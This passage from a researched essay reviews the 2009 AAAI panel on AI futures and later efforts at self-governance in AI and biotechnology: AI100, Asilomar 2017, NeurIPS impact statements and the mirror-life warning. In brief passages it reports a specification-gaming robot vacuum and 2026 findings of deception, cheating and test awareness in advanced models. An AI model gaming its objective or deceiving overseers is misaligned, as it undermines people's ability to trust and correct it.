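McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, did not share the comfort that the panel wanted to communicate. When someone later emailed him to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about. The IJCAI conference programme, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Tambe and Waltz among the speakers at the July session but not McAllester, perhaps for an ordinary reason such as travel. Horvitz and Selman noted that some panelists wanted more research on intelligence explosions, but a reader could not have guessed that one of the panel's three subgroup chairs thought an explosion might be twenty years away.

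Barbara Grosz of Harvard, another member, gave a more cautious summary in her 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. She listed disagreement among AI researchers about loss of control as one of the panel's findings. Many researchers had become more concerned by then, which may have influenced what she emphasised.

AAAI seems never to have published a final report, which could have set out the arguments and the disagreement. The New York Times expected one before the end of 2009. When Horvitz and Selman reprinted their text in a 2012 book about the singularity, the abstract still described the final report as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page for the panel has only the interim report, slides from the July session and a link to the Times story.

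### The chairs' comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman had hoped to produce a statement as clear and concise as the biologists', but they stressed that they faced neither a moratorium nor a sudden advance. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers often found the pace disappointing. Some panel members thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts. The chairs gave the example of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity is Near*, which was about to become a film.

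These differences help explain why the panel produced no rules. AI researchers had not paused their work, and no funder was waiting for advice, so they could carry on whether or not the panel agreed on anything.

Selman later said that AI also differed from biology in having no obvious equivalent to physical containment, which could greatly reduce the risk from biologists' experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars need much of it too. Horvitz had raised one form of containment in 2009, when he told The New York Times that scientists might do some AI research in a high-security laboratory. He and Selman did not mention this idea in the interim report.

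### Headlines before findings

Because the panel met in private and the interim report did not appear until August, journalists published first. The New York Times ran a front-page story describing scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. Arlidge (2009) went further in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, writing in Times Online that worried researchers had held a "secret meeting". Much later in the article, he reported that the same scientists dismissed fears of the singularity as fanciful. A panel that wanted to calm the public would probably have done better to let reporters in, or to publish its findings before talking to them.

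Wallach and Allen could not see why the story was on the front page, since it contained no immediate news. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. Mitchell said he had arrived at the AAAI meeting very optimistic and left wanting to be more outspoken about these issues, especially the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

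Later critics concentrated on the panel's reassurance. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, accepted that people might keep control of intelligent machines, but asked which people would. He expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetime of children already born. Their owners could use them to put people out of work, invade privacy or keep a dictator in power. He argued that human minds have a physical basis, so engineers should eventually be able to build better ones. That supports the panel's existing view that such machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they will arrive.

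On internet forums, people worried about AI complained that they could find nothing from the panel to justify its position. One participant replied that the critics had neither asked the panel members for their reasons nor made their own case in academic journals. This was a fair point, although the panel itself had recommended sharing the rationale.

The 2012 book included two replies to the panel. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the interim report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one might come fairly soon. He pointed to findings from neuroscience and to "deep machine learning", which he described as a niche. He wrote that simply dismissing the more dramatic possibilities might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was friendly, although the panel had rejected his ideas. He agreed on the importance of improving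 collaboration between people and machines, and thought that this and continued discussion were the best way to secure a good outcome.

### The case for the panel

The panel's doubts were reasonable given the evidence available in 2009. Selman recalled that machines still could not really see or hear after more than 50 years of research. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed something else would tell the machine about its surroundings. Even Stanley, in Selman's words, had driven around "blind". The field also had a history of excessive optimism, as Arel acknowledged. Anyone who predicted each year that there would be no intelligence explosion would have been right every time, but would have had no warning of a year when the prediction was going to be wrong.

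The panel also asked for research into better verification, clearer explanations and smoother handovers. This work would be useful whether or not there was ever an intelligence explosion, so people who disagreed about the long term could support it. But Horvitz and Selman did not say how much it should cost, who should pay for it or who would check that it happened. The British academies that reviewed nanotechnology had specified all three, which made it easy to show that the government had fallen short.

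The advice about the public is harder to defend. A more accurate message would have been that most members expected no intelligence explosion soon, that at least one thought it might come within decades, and that nobody had a good way to estimate the chance. This would have been less soothing, but the panel could have published it without first settling the disagreement. Grosz's slides also record that the panel saw clear value in repeating the exercise, a conclusion Horvitz and Selman left out of the interim report. Horvitz later helped turn that idea into AI100, a series of studies at Stanford planned to last a century.

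## AI societies after the panel: later studies, conference rules and how the 2009 judgments held up

The AAAI panel's clearest successor is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a review of AI that experts are to repeat every five years for a century. Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the panel as AAAI's president, asked Stanford University to host the study in early 2014, and Stanford accepted that June. He traced the plan to the panel in a memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014). The panel had raised more questions than one meeting could deal with, so he wanted a programme that would keep returning to them. He and his wife, Mary, paid for the endowment.

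Horvitz's colleagues agreed about where the idea came from. The committee that oversees AI100 wrote in the preface to the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), that the project was "modeled on" the AAAI study. Five of the 17 people who wrote the report had sat on the AAAI panel, including their chair, Peter Stone of the University of Texas. So had four of the seven members of the committee that recruited them. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another member of the 2009 panel, now chairs AI100's committee.

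The panel therefore has a well-documented influence on later studies. That influence doesn't necessarily extend to what researchers do, because AI100 has no grants or publications to withhold. Horvitz's plan made the committee responsible for getting the findings to "relevant organizations and people", who were free to ignore them.

### The 2015 letter and the change of mood

It is harder to credit the panel with the open letter published in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks. The letter, which more than 8,000 people signed, called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described that research in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They named the panel as one of several earlier efforts and called their document a "natural continuation" of them.

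The AAAI panel had asked for better ways to verify what a complex system might do. Russell and colleagues explained why even a successful proof might not be enough. Such a proof shows that "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the machine's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$." But the assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may poorly describe what people want. To illustrate the second problem, they described a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to pick up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. An engineer could prove that this robot meets its specification. Russell and colleagues therefore wanted work on choosing the right requirements, and on keeping human control of a system that turns out to have the wrong ones.

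The panel had wanted to tell the public that extreme outcomes were unlikely. Russell and colleagues argued that even unlikely outcomes justify a modest investment in research if their probability isn't negligible, just as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. They also doubted that experts could confidently call the probability negligible. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

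After the letter, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research projects. This was adoption by a funder, and some researchers did work they might not otherwise have done. But the AAAI panel deserves little of the credit, because six years had passed, the funder was new, and one citation in an introduction is weak evidence of influence.

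Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, didn't claim the credit either. In his slides, he attributed researchers' growing concern to "a series of events" in the field, above all that machines were at last starting to see and hear. Researchers could now connect perception to planning and reasoning methods developed years before. The advance came largely from neural networks, whose modern form dates from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that nobody had predicted it and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The people who changed their minds were apparently responding to results in their own laboratories that the 2009 panel could not have shown them.

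Selman also reported that researchers had not agreed on what to do. He thought they might agree to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on an AI system's behaviour or a second AI system that monitors the first while it runs.

### Three AI100 reports on loss of control

Horvitz's memo had put loss of control on AI100's agenda. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research would make them less likely. Like the panel, he combined this curiosity with reassurance. He wrote that studies could calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, and he worried that public anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

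The first report was mostly reassuring. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", described a race of superhuman robots as not on the horizon "or probably even possible", and warned that fear could slow AI's development or drive it underground. The overseeing committee had asked for a report on life in a typical North American city in 2030, which left little room for anything more remote, and had excluded military uses.

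An article reposted by gotcha! quotes reservations about the 2016 report from Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who were outside the project and had co-written the research priorities paper. Tegmark said some AI researchers thought the claim about superhuman robots was too pessimistic about what machines could do. Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the report was too rosy. Critics made much the same objection in 2009. An expert can rule out an imminent threat by looking at existing machines, but showing that something is probably impossible takes a far stronger argument, and the 2016 report's summary does not include one.

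They also wrote that AI systems were specialised and that each application typically needed years of research and careful construction. Grosz and Stone (2018) defended the focus on such systems in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, describing generalised intelligence as "much further from realization". This description was accurate in 2016 but a poor guide to the years before 2030, because one general-purpose system can now write software, translate, tutor and answer medical questions without a separate research project for each.

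The second report appeared in September 2021. The World Economic Forum (2021) summarised its position as the view that worries about superintelligent machines were still premature. The report treated incompetent machines as a greater concern than brilliant malevolent ones. Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* highlights discrimination by algorithms and deliberate deception among the risks. (HAI is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which administers AI100.) These dangers were already affecting people, so it was reasonable to discuss them at length. But OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later, and the picture of AI as a collection of narrow tools was soon out of date.

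The project's leaders later wrote in a different tone. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz, McIlraith, Stone and Vincent Conitzer suggested that the next several decades might be a turning point comparable to the industrial revolution. They wanted researchers to study both the immediate and the long-term effects, and regretted the growing divide between the people working on each. Three of the four had been on the 2009 panel.

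The third AI100 report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford led a panel of 12, smaller than the previous panels. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's main findings. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging, while older ethical concerns need more attention than ever. Ten years earlier, the first AI100 report had called the frightening portrayals of AI fictional. Another finding is that cybersecurity is both a major area for abuse and a way powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm.

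AI100's great advantage over a single review is that its panels answer the same standing questions and can assess earlier panels' work. Wooldridge did so in public. According to the notice for his talk, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), he would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders had underestimated what scaling (building AI systems with ever more data and computing power) would achieve. AAAI never published a comparable account of what its 2009 panel got right and wrong.

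Five years is a long gap between reports in a field that moves this fast. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the latest panel's warning: "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". Horvitz's plan allowed the committee to commission special studies between the regular ones, which would help but would not give AI100 any authority. The latest panel found that the public has had little say in how companies and governments develop and use AI. It argues that society should treat the use of AI as a collective choice, but it cannot make anyone offer the public that choice.

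### AAAI tries again

AAAI later convened a second presidential panel, on the future of AI research. Its president, Francesca Rossi, selected 24 experienced researchers, who held monthly calls and one full-day meeting in person between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The panel's report (AAAI, 2025) has a chapter on each of 17 topics, covering its history, current trends and open problems. The report is much more detailed than the few pages published in 2009, which gives readers more to check.

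The panel also surveyed the field, and 475 people responded. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some 82% thought that if private companies developed AGI, it should be publicly owned. But 70% opposed the idea of halting AGI research until such systems could be fully controlled.

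The survey corrected one fault of 2009, when the phrase "overall skepticism" hid a disagreement among the panel's members. It published percentages, so readers can see how large the minority is, but these don't show who could act on the answers. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, whereas a small number of American and Chinese organisations, mostly companies, build the most capable systems. A large majority of respondents could favour public ownership without any of those companies having to respond.

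It is also hard to say whether the doubts about scaling were right. The 2026 AI100 panel reported that scaling had driven the main advances of the previous five years but was running short of data and affordable computing power, and that developers were turning to systems that spend longer reasoning. People who expected progress to need new methods can cite this shift as evidence, though those who expected rapid progress can reply that the shift did little to slow it.

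AAAI's second report, like its first, was not binding. The association runs a major conference and publishes research, so it could have made some of the panel's advice a requirement for authors, but the panel wrote about research directions instead.

### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

AI researchers went back to Asilomar in January 2017, at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute. More than 100 people attended, including economists, lawyers, philosophers, and researchers from universities and companies. The organisers collected principles from earlier reports, asked participants to revise them in small groups, and surveyed everyone present. They kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

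Of the 23 principles that survived, five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues. The last group goes well beyond anything the AAAI panel had proposed. One of its principles is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and another is to impose strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, so some of them were in a position to put the principles into practice.

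The 90% threshold made the list look like a consensus, and probably also made it vague. A principle that required a company to stop doing something specific would have had difficulty reaching 90%. Under the race avoidance principle, for example, teams should cooperate actively so that they don't cut corners on safety, but there is no definition of cutting corners and nobody has to report doing it. If two companies release rival models a week apart after brief testing, each can maintain that its testing was adequate.

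Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who study how societies govern new technology, criticised the meeting in *The Guardian* a few weeks later. They thought a discussion among selected experts was no substitute for a messier and more democratic one. Krimsky made a similar complaint about the biologists of 1975, but those biologists had at least produced advice that a funder could use.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a broader objection in a 2019 article, *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Medicine also relies on general principles, but doctors share a duty to their patients, have a long history of working out what the principles mean in practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers have none of these to the same degree. On this view, the Asilomar list is weak more because no profession can enforce it than because of how it is worded.

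An experiment on another society's rules supports the worry. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and two colleagues at North Carolina State University tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists. They gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of short cases that required an ethical decision, and showed only some of them the code first. The researchers found no evidence that seeing the code changed the decisions. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, and a code might work slowly through teaching or by giving a worried employee something to cite. Still, this is one of the few direct tests of whether a society's text changes behaviour.

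Outsiders have also tried to judge compliance with the Asilomar principles. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the number kept at zero, though its text claims only that most conflict with current practice. Neither claim deserves much weight, since most of the principles are too general for anyone to show that they have been broken. The clearest official response came in 2018, when California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution supporting the principles.

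### A conference makes authors write about harm

A few annual conferences act as gatekeepers in AI research, because academic careers in the field depend heavily on getting papers into them. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, announced that every submission had to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year and accepted about a fifth.

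A group within ACM had suggested something similar two years earlier. In the 2018 article *It's Time to Do Something*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and his colleagues proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the negative effects of their work as well as the benefits. They pointed out that this needed no new law or institution, because reviewers were already reading the papers. The proposal was modest, but unlike the Asilomar principles, it gave specific people, the reviewers, the job of carrying it out.

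The rule had an immediate effect. Hardly any AI papers had contained such a section before, but the roughly 1,900 papers the conference accepted in 2020 did. Authors could, however, use the section to state that the question did not apply to them. Few of the reviews in other fields left such a complete record of compliance.

The content of the statements was less impressive. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern analysed a sample of 300 in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, published in 2021. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. For instance, a researcher who has found a faster way to train any kind of model can truthfully say that it might help doctors and might also help someone who builds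 surveillance systems. That statement would meet the requirement, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the particular method from it.

Some statements were much better. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, won an award at the 2020 conference. It warned that people could use such models for misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays, all of which later became common. The conference can't take much credit for this warning, because OpenAI had already delayed the full release of an earlier model in 2019 over similar concerns. The rule also didn't require OpenAI to do anything about the dangers in its paper.

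For a 2022 study, *AI Ethics Statements*, Carolyn Ashurst and three colleagues collected all the statements from accepted papers. They concluded that organisers needed to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance, and to be more open about how they would use the statements. An author in 2020 had little reason to spend a day thinking about harm, because a thoughtful statement was unlikely to get a weak paper accepted and a frank one might draw an ethics reviewer's attention.

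By the time the study appeared, NeurIPS had dropped the compulsory section. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist on matters such as whether other researchers could reproduce the results. The checklist included a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, which they could answer with yes, no or not applicable.

NeurIPS later tightened the checklist's formal requirements. Under its 2025 instructions, the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors have to state whether they discuss both positive and negative effects, and whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models at high risk of misuse. They may answer no if they justify it. NeurIPS can therefore reject a paper much more easily for omitting the checklist than for giving an unconvincing answer.

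ICML, another leading conference, did the opposite and introduced a compulsory impact statement in 2024. But its template included a stock sentence for ordinary cases, which authors can copy to meet the requirement. The sentence acknowledges many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

One trial suggests that checklist answers improve when a person or a model reads them. In 2024 NeurIPS let authors submit drafts to a language model that compared their checklist answers with the paper. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and in a survey afterwards 70% of respondents said they would revise the paper or their answers in response. These volunteers were reporting their intentions, so the effect on authors in general was probably smaller. The result is consistent with what happened at the stem cell society's journal, where editors barely read the checklists,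 which were often incomplete.

Any conference is limited in what it can achieve because it receives work after the researchers have finished it, and often after they have posted it online. NIH asked about containment before it paid for an experiment. Companies can also avoid the conference's rule by not submitting. This matters more than it did in 2020, because the leading developers now describe many of their most capable models in documents they publish themselves, or don't describe them publicly.

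### The criminals arrived

The AAAI panel's most specific warning was about criminal uses of AI. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz extended the warning to uses by governments and imagined malicious software that ran experiments to improve its performance.

The warning has held up well. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Criminals have also used AI to imitate people. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which the faces and voices of senior colleagues were faked.

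The details differ from what the panel expected. It imagined a virus that would learn about one person for months and then act almost alone. The British agency described familiar kinds of attack that had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. So the main change was in how many attacks people could afford to make. A criminal who once needed a skilled accomplice for every break-in, and so had to choose targets carefully, can now try thousands with a cheap AI agent.

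The panel was right about the danger, and its advice to start defensive research early was good. Security researchers did a great deal of relevant work in the following years, but nothing links that work to the panel, and companies and governments already had strong reasons to protect their computers.

Members of the 2009 AAAI panel had also taken robotic weapons seriously, and the 2026 AI100 panel found that military AI had become a transformative force in active conflicts. The AAAI panel had recommended no limits on military AI, so there were none for anyone to adopt or ignore.

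### The doubts about control

It is harder to mark the panel's scepticism about loss of control. No machine had escaped human control on a large scale by late 2026, which might seem to settle the matter in the panel's favour. It settles very little. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of such a disaster at 0.5% a year in 2009, and a worried colleague had put it at 2%. Over 17 years the chances of seeing no disaster would be

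$$0.995^{17} \approx 0.92 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.98^{17} \approx 0.71.$$

The sceptic and the worried colleague both expected the quiet record that followed, so it favours the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who found the two equally believable in 2009 should now give the sceptic a probability of about 56%. Even that figure assumes the risk stayed the same every year, while the worried colleague might well have expected most of it to come later, with more capable machines.

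Evidence about how machines behave is more informative than the absence of a catastrophe, and it has shifted against the panel's judgments. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who chairs an international review of AI safety, told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This evidence shows that some of the abilities AI would need to escape human control are appearing, which nobody could have shown in 2009, but it does not prove that people will lose control.

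Experts no longer report the comfort that the panel wanted to share with the public. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists, who answered in rounds and could reconsider after seeing a summary of the group's views. They judged that many of the risks could have catastrophic outcomes. They were a different group from the 2009 panel and answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

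The panel's best argument against an intelligence explosion was that no existing project seemed likely to produce a self-improving system. That argument also no longer holds, because developers now openly try to build one. In November 2026 Stanford HAI hosted a talk by the entrepreneur Richard Socher on automating scientific discovery by pointing AI "first at itself" and then at other sciences.

David McAllester, the panel member who took self-improvement most seriously, expected people to be able to talk easily with computers before computers could improve themselves. People can now do so, within the couple of decades he allowed. The interim report left out his view, so its readers had no reason to reconsider self-improvement when computers became fluent in conversation.

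## Biotechnology in 2024–2026: the mirror-life warning and the 2025 Asilomar meeting

The AAAI panel responded to a distant danger with reassurance. In December 2024 a group of biologists instead warned in the journal *Science* against making an organism that nobody could yet make. Two months later about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology as a whole. Some of them had signed the warning, including Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford who helped organise the meeting, and David Relman, who co-chaired its discussions of pathogens and biological weapons. The biologists had made one central request in their warning, while the people at Asilomar published 27 separate documents.

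### An organism that some of the signatories had wanted to build

Mirror life would be made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things, as a left glove mirrors a right one. Biologists worry that immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria would not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a short article in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that somebody might be able to make mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and worked in fields ranging from immunology to plant disease and ecology. They also published a 300-page technical report to support the article.

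According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, and some signatories of the 2024 warning had shared a multimillion-dollar grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to build mirror cells. Another signatory, George Church, had promoted the idea in *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Church and Regis expected mirror organisms to be safe because they would not interact with other life. The signatories concluded that this same property made them dangerous, because nothing would stop an organism from spreading if no other living thing could infect, eat or fight it off.

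Some of these scientists gave up a goal of their own, which counts in the warning's favour. But the sacrifice was modest, because mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, few laboratories had aimed to make them, and the signatories thought chemists could make the most useful products, such as mirror-image drugs, without the bacteria.

The concern came partly from outside the field. Ornes writes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a later signatory, to study biosecurity, including this risk. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate at the World Health Organization (WHO), contrasts the public agencies that paid for the early science with the philanthropies,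 linked to people concerned about human extinction, that are behind much of the recent alarm. Biologists did the analysis and signed it, so the warning is still mostly a self-review, but a funder helped to choose the subject.

### What they asked for

Adamala and colleagues asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders to make clear that research with that goal would not be supported. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these molecules cannot reproduce and may be useful in longer-lasting medicines, and they had no objection to research on ordinary synthetic cells. Slides on the National Academies website list two further proposals: open research into the risks that does not bring anyone closer to making mirror bacteria, and discussion of how to govern technologies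 that might lead to them.

The signatories' request covered mirror organisms "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", as quoted by Common Dreams. This broke sharply with 1975, when weakened bacteria had made agreement possible. Two signatories explained the reason in Think Global Health. Making mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories could prevent an accident, but somebody else could deliberately remove that safeguard. The 1975 organisers had kept deliberate misuse off the agenda, so they never had to decide whether a weakened strain would protect against it.

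Some biologists doubted the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argued that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and not survive well. He also questioned the value of raising an alarm so far in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the article as a call for a moratorium and notes that other researchers also question the value of such an early alarm.

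The evidence about immunity is also incomplete. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group concerned with extreme risks, as saying that checking whether immune systems would miss mirror bacteria "shouldn't be hard" with a laboratory and some money. His group has drawn up questions that scientists could study without moving closer to a mirror organism. Biologists in 1975 were in a worse position, because they could learn whether some experiments were dangerous only by doing them. But experts convened by the British government in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life were created.

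### Who has acted on the warning

The warning soon attracted official attention. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board describes a potentially catastrophic threat and calls for clear "red lines" and perhaps a dedicated global forum. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, list several other responses and propose an optical test for mirror organisms that might one day help inspectors enforce a ban. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report their own news, also lists a WHO explainer and a commitment from the British government.

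| Date | Body | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| September 2025 | Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety | Endorsed the signatories' recommendations |
| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American charity | Published its reasons for refusing to fund work towards mirror organisms |
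| February 2026 | Nuclear Threat Initiative and China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Jointly called for national and international frameworks against mirror life |
| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called for red lines well before mirror life becomes possible |
| By July 2026 | British government | Promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks |

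Most of these bodies can only advise, but funders can withhold money. Ireland reports that several in the United States have either refused to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life or made clear that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. This is a limited form of adoption, because a refusal binds only the people who want that funder's money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity, proposes in *Risky Business* that funders jointly restrict money for high-risk mirror biology. The most valuable members of such an agreement would be the large public agencies that paid for the early work, including the US National Science Foundation, its Chinese counterpart and the European Commission.

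Some of the responses are less independent than they look, because they were supported by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that the warning's authors later set up. According to the US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the fund requested and paid for the academies' workshop on the subject. The fund also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drawing up recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. One of the group's four co-chairs is Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, which awards the EU's grants for basic research. She serves in a personal capacity, so her participation does not commit the council.

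Scientific societies have mostly provided places to talk. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium on regulation at a meeting of the Japanese Society for Cell Synthesis Research, where the fund's deputy director spoke by video. The American Association of Immunologists publicised its members' part in the warning (AAI, 2025). Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had put a moratorium in place by February 2026. He thought an agreement not to do research that leads directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial.

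### Has anyone stopped?

In 2025 two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported no known group working towards mirror organisms. The leaders of some earlier, publicly funded projects have publicly changed their minds, which is good evidence that practice has changed in those laboratories. But nobody inspects laboratories for this work or keeps a register of it, so a group that kept quiet might go unnoticed.

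The warning may also deserve less credit than the analysis behind it, because Adamala, Kay and others presumably decided to stop their own work before they signed the article urging others to stop. The article could still discourage new groups from starting, which matters more as the work becomes easier.

Stopping work toward a mirror organism was relatively easy because the goal was so remote. It is harder to agree on research that could help someone make one but also has ordinary uses. In other slides on the National Academies site, scientists who issued the warning say that nobody should fund or conduct research to establish "key enabling technologies". Fady told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one especially important component of a mirror cell, which others want to use to manufacture mirror molecules. He could accept that use if researchers never put the component into a living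 organism or a synthetic cell.

Scientists and companies have drugs, patents and current research to lose from restrictions. People in biomedicine and biotechnology worry that broad restrictions would stifle useful products, while biosecurity specialists tend to want wider restrictions. Gérard Escher, an adviser at GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, prefers a few clear, narrow red lines to a sweeping framework. Narrow lines would be easier to enforce, but if they covered only the finished mirror organism, anyone could still develop what is needed to make it.

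Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, has discussed possible futures with scientists, officials and funders. Many first thought self-regulation might be enough. After she took them through scenarios in which biological tools became widely available or international tension led a state to seek a new weapon, many of the experts considered existing controls inadequate. Scenarios can make an unlikely event feel likely, so the experts' answers may reflect the persuasive effect of the scenarios as well as weaknesses in the controls. Zakaria also asked people who say it is too early to regulate which developments would show that it no longer was, and who is responsible for watching for them.

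By November 2026 there was still no general answer. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), by Glickstein and four colleagues at RAND, treats the policy discussion as still emerging and aims to give officials a common set of facts. RAND paid for the guide itself, but one co-author, Matthew Nicotra, had signed the 2024 warning.

### Three hundred people at Asilomar

The historian Luis Campos of Rice University was the lead organiser of the Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology meeting, held on 23–26 February 2025. He wanted to respond to criticisms of the 1975 meeting as well as mark its anniversary. A fifth of the participants were early in their careers. The meeting included scientists from China and the Global South, which had sent nobody in 1975, as well as activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups.

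The 2025 Asilomar meeting covered five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life, engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and how to involve the public and share control of the technology. With so many topics, the participants had no single decision to make, and no regulator had asked them for one.

Cobb reports that one participant at the 2025 meeting tried to show that his synthetic microbe was safe by saying he would happily drink it, much as a researcher at the 1975 meeting had claimed to have swallowed his own engineered bacteria. But the participants in 2025 also spent hours discussing how to measure the risks of releasing engineered organisms into the environment, which biologists had hardly considered in 1975. When somebody asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this, they were told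 that it did not.

The organisers had planned for participants to write statements that others could sign. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes three months of drafting, revision and endorsement after the meeting. This produced 27 "entreaties". The organisers defined an entreaty as "an endorsed and earnest request for consideration". *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that each needed at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers, about a tenth of those present.

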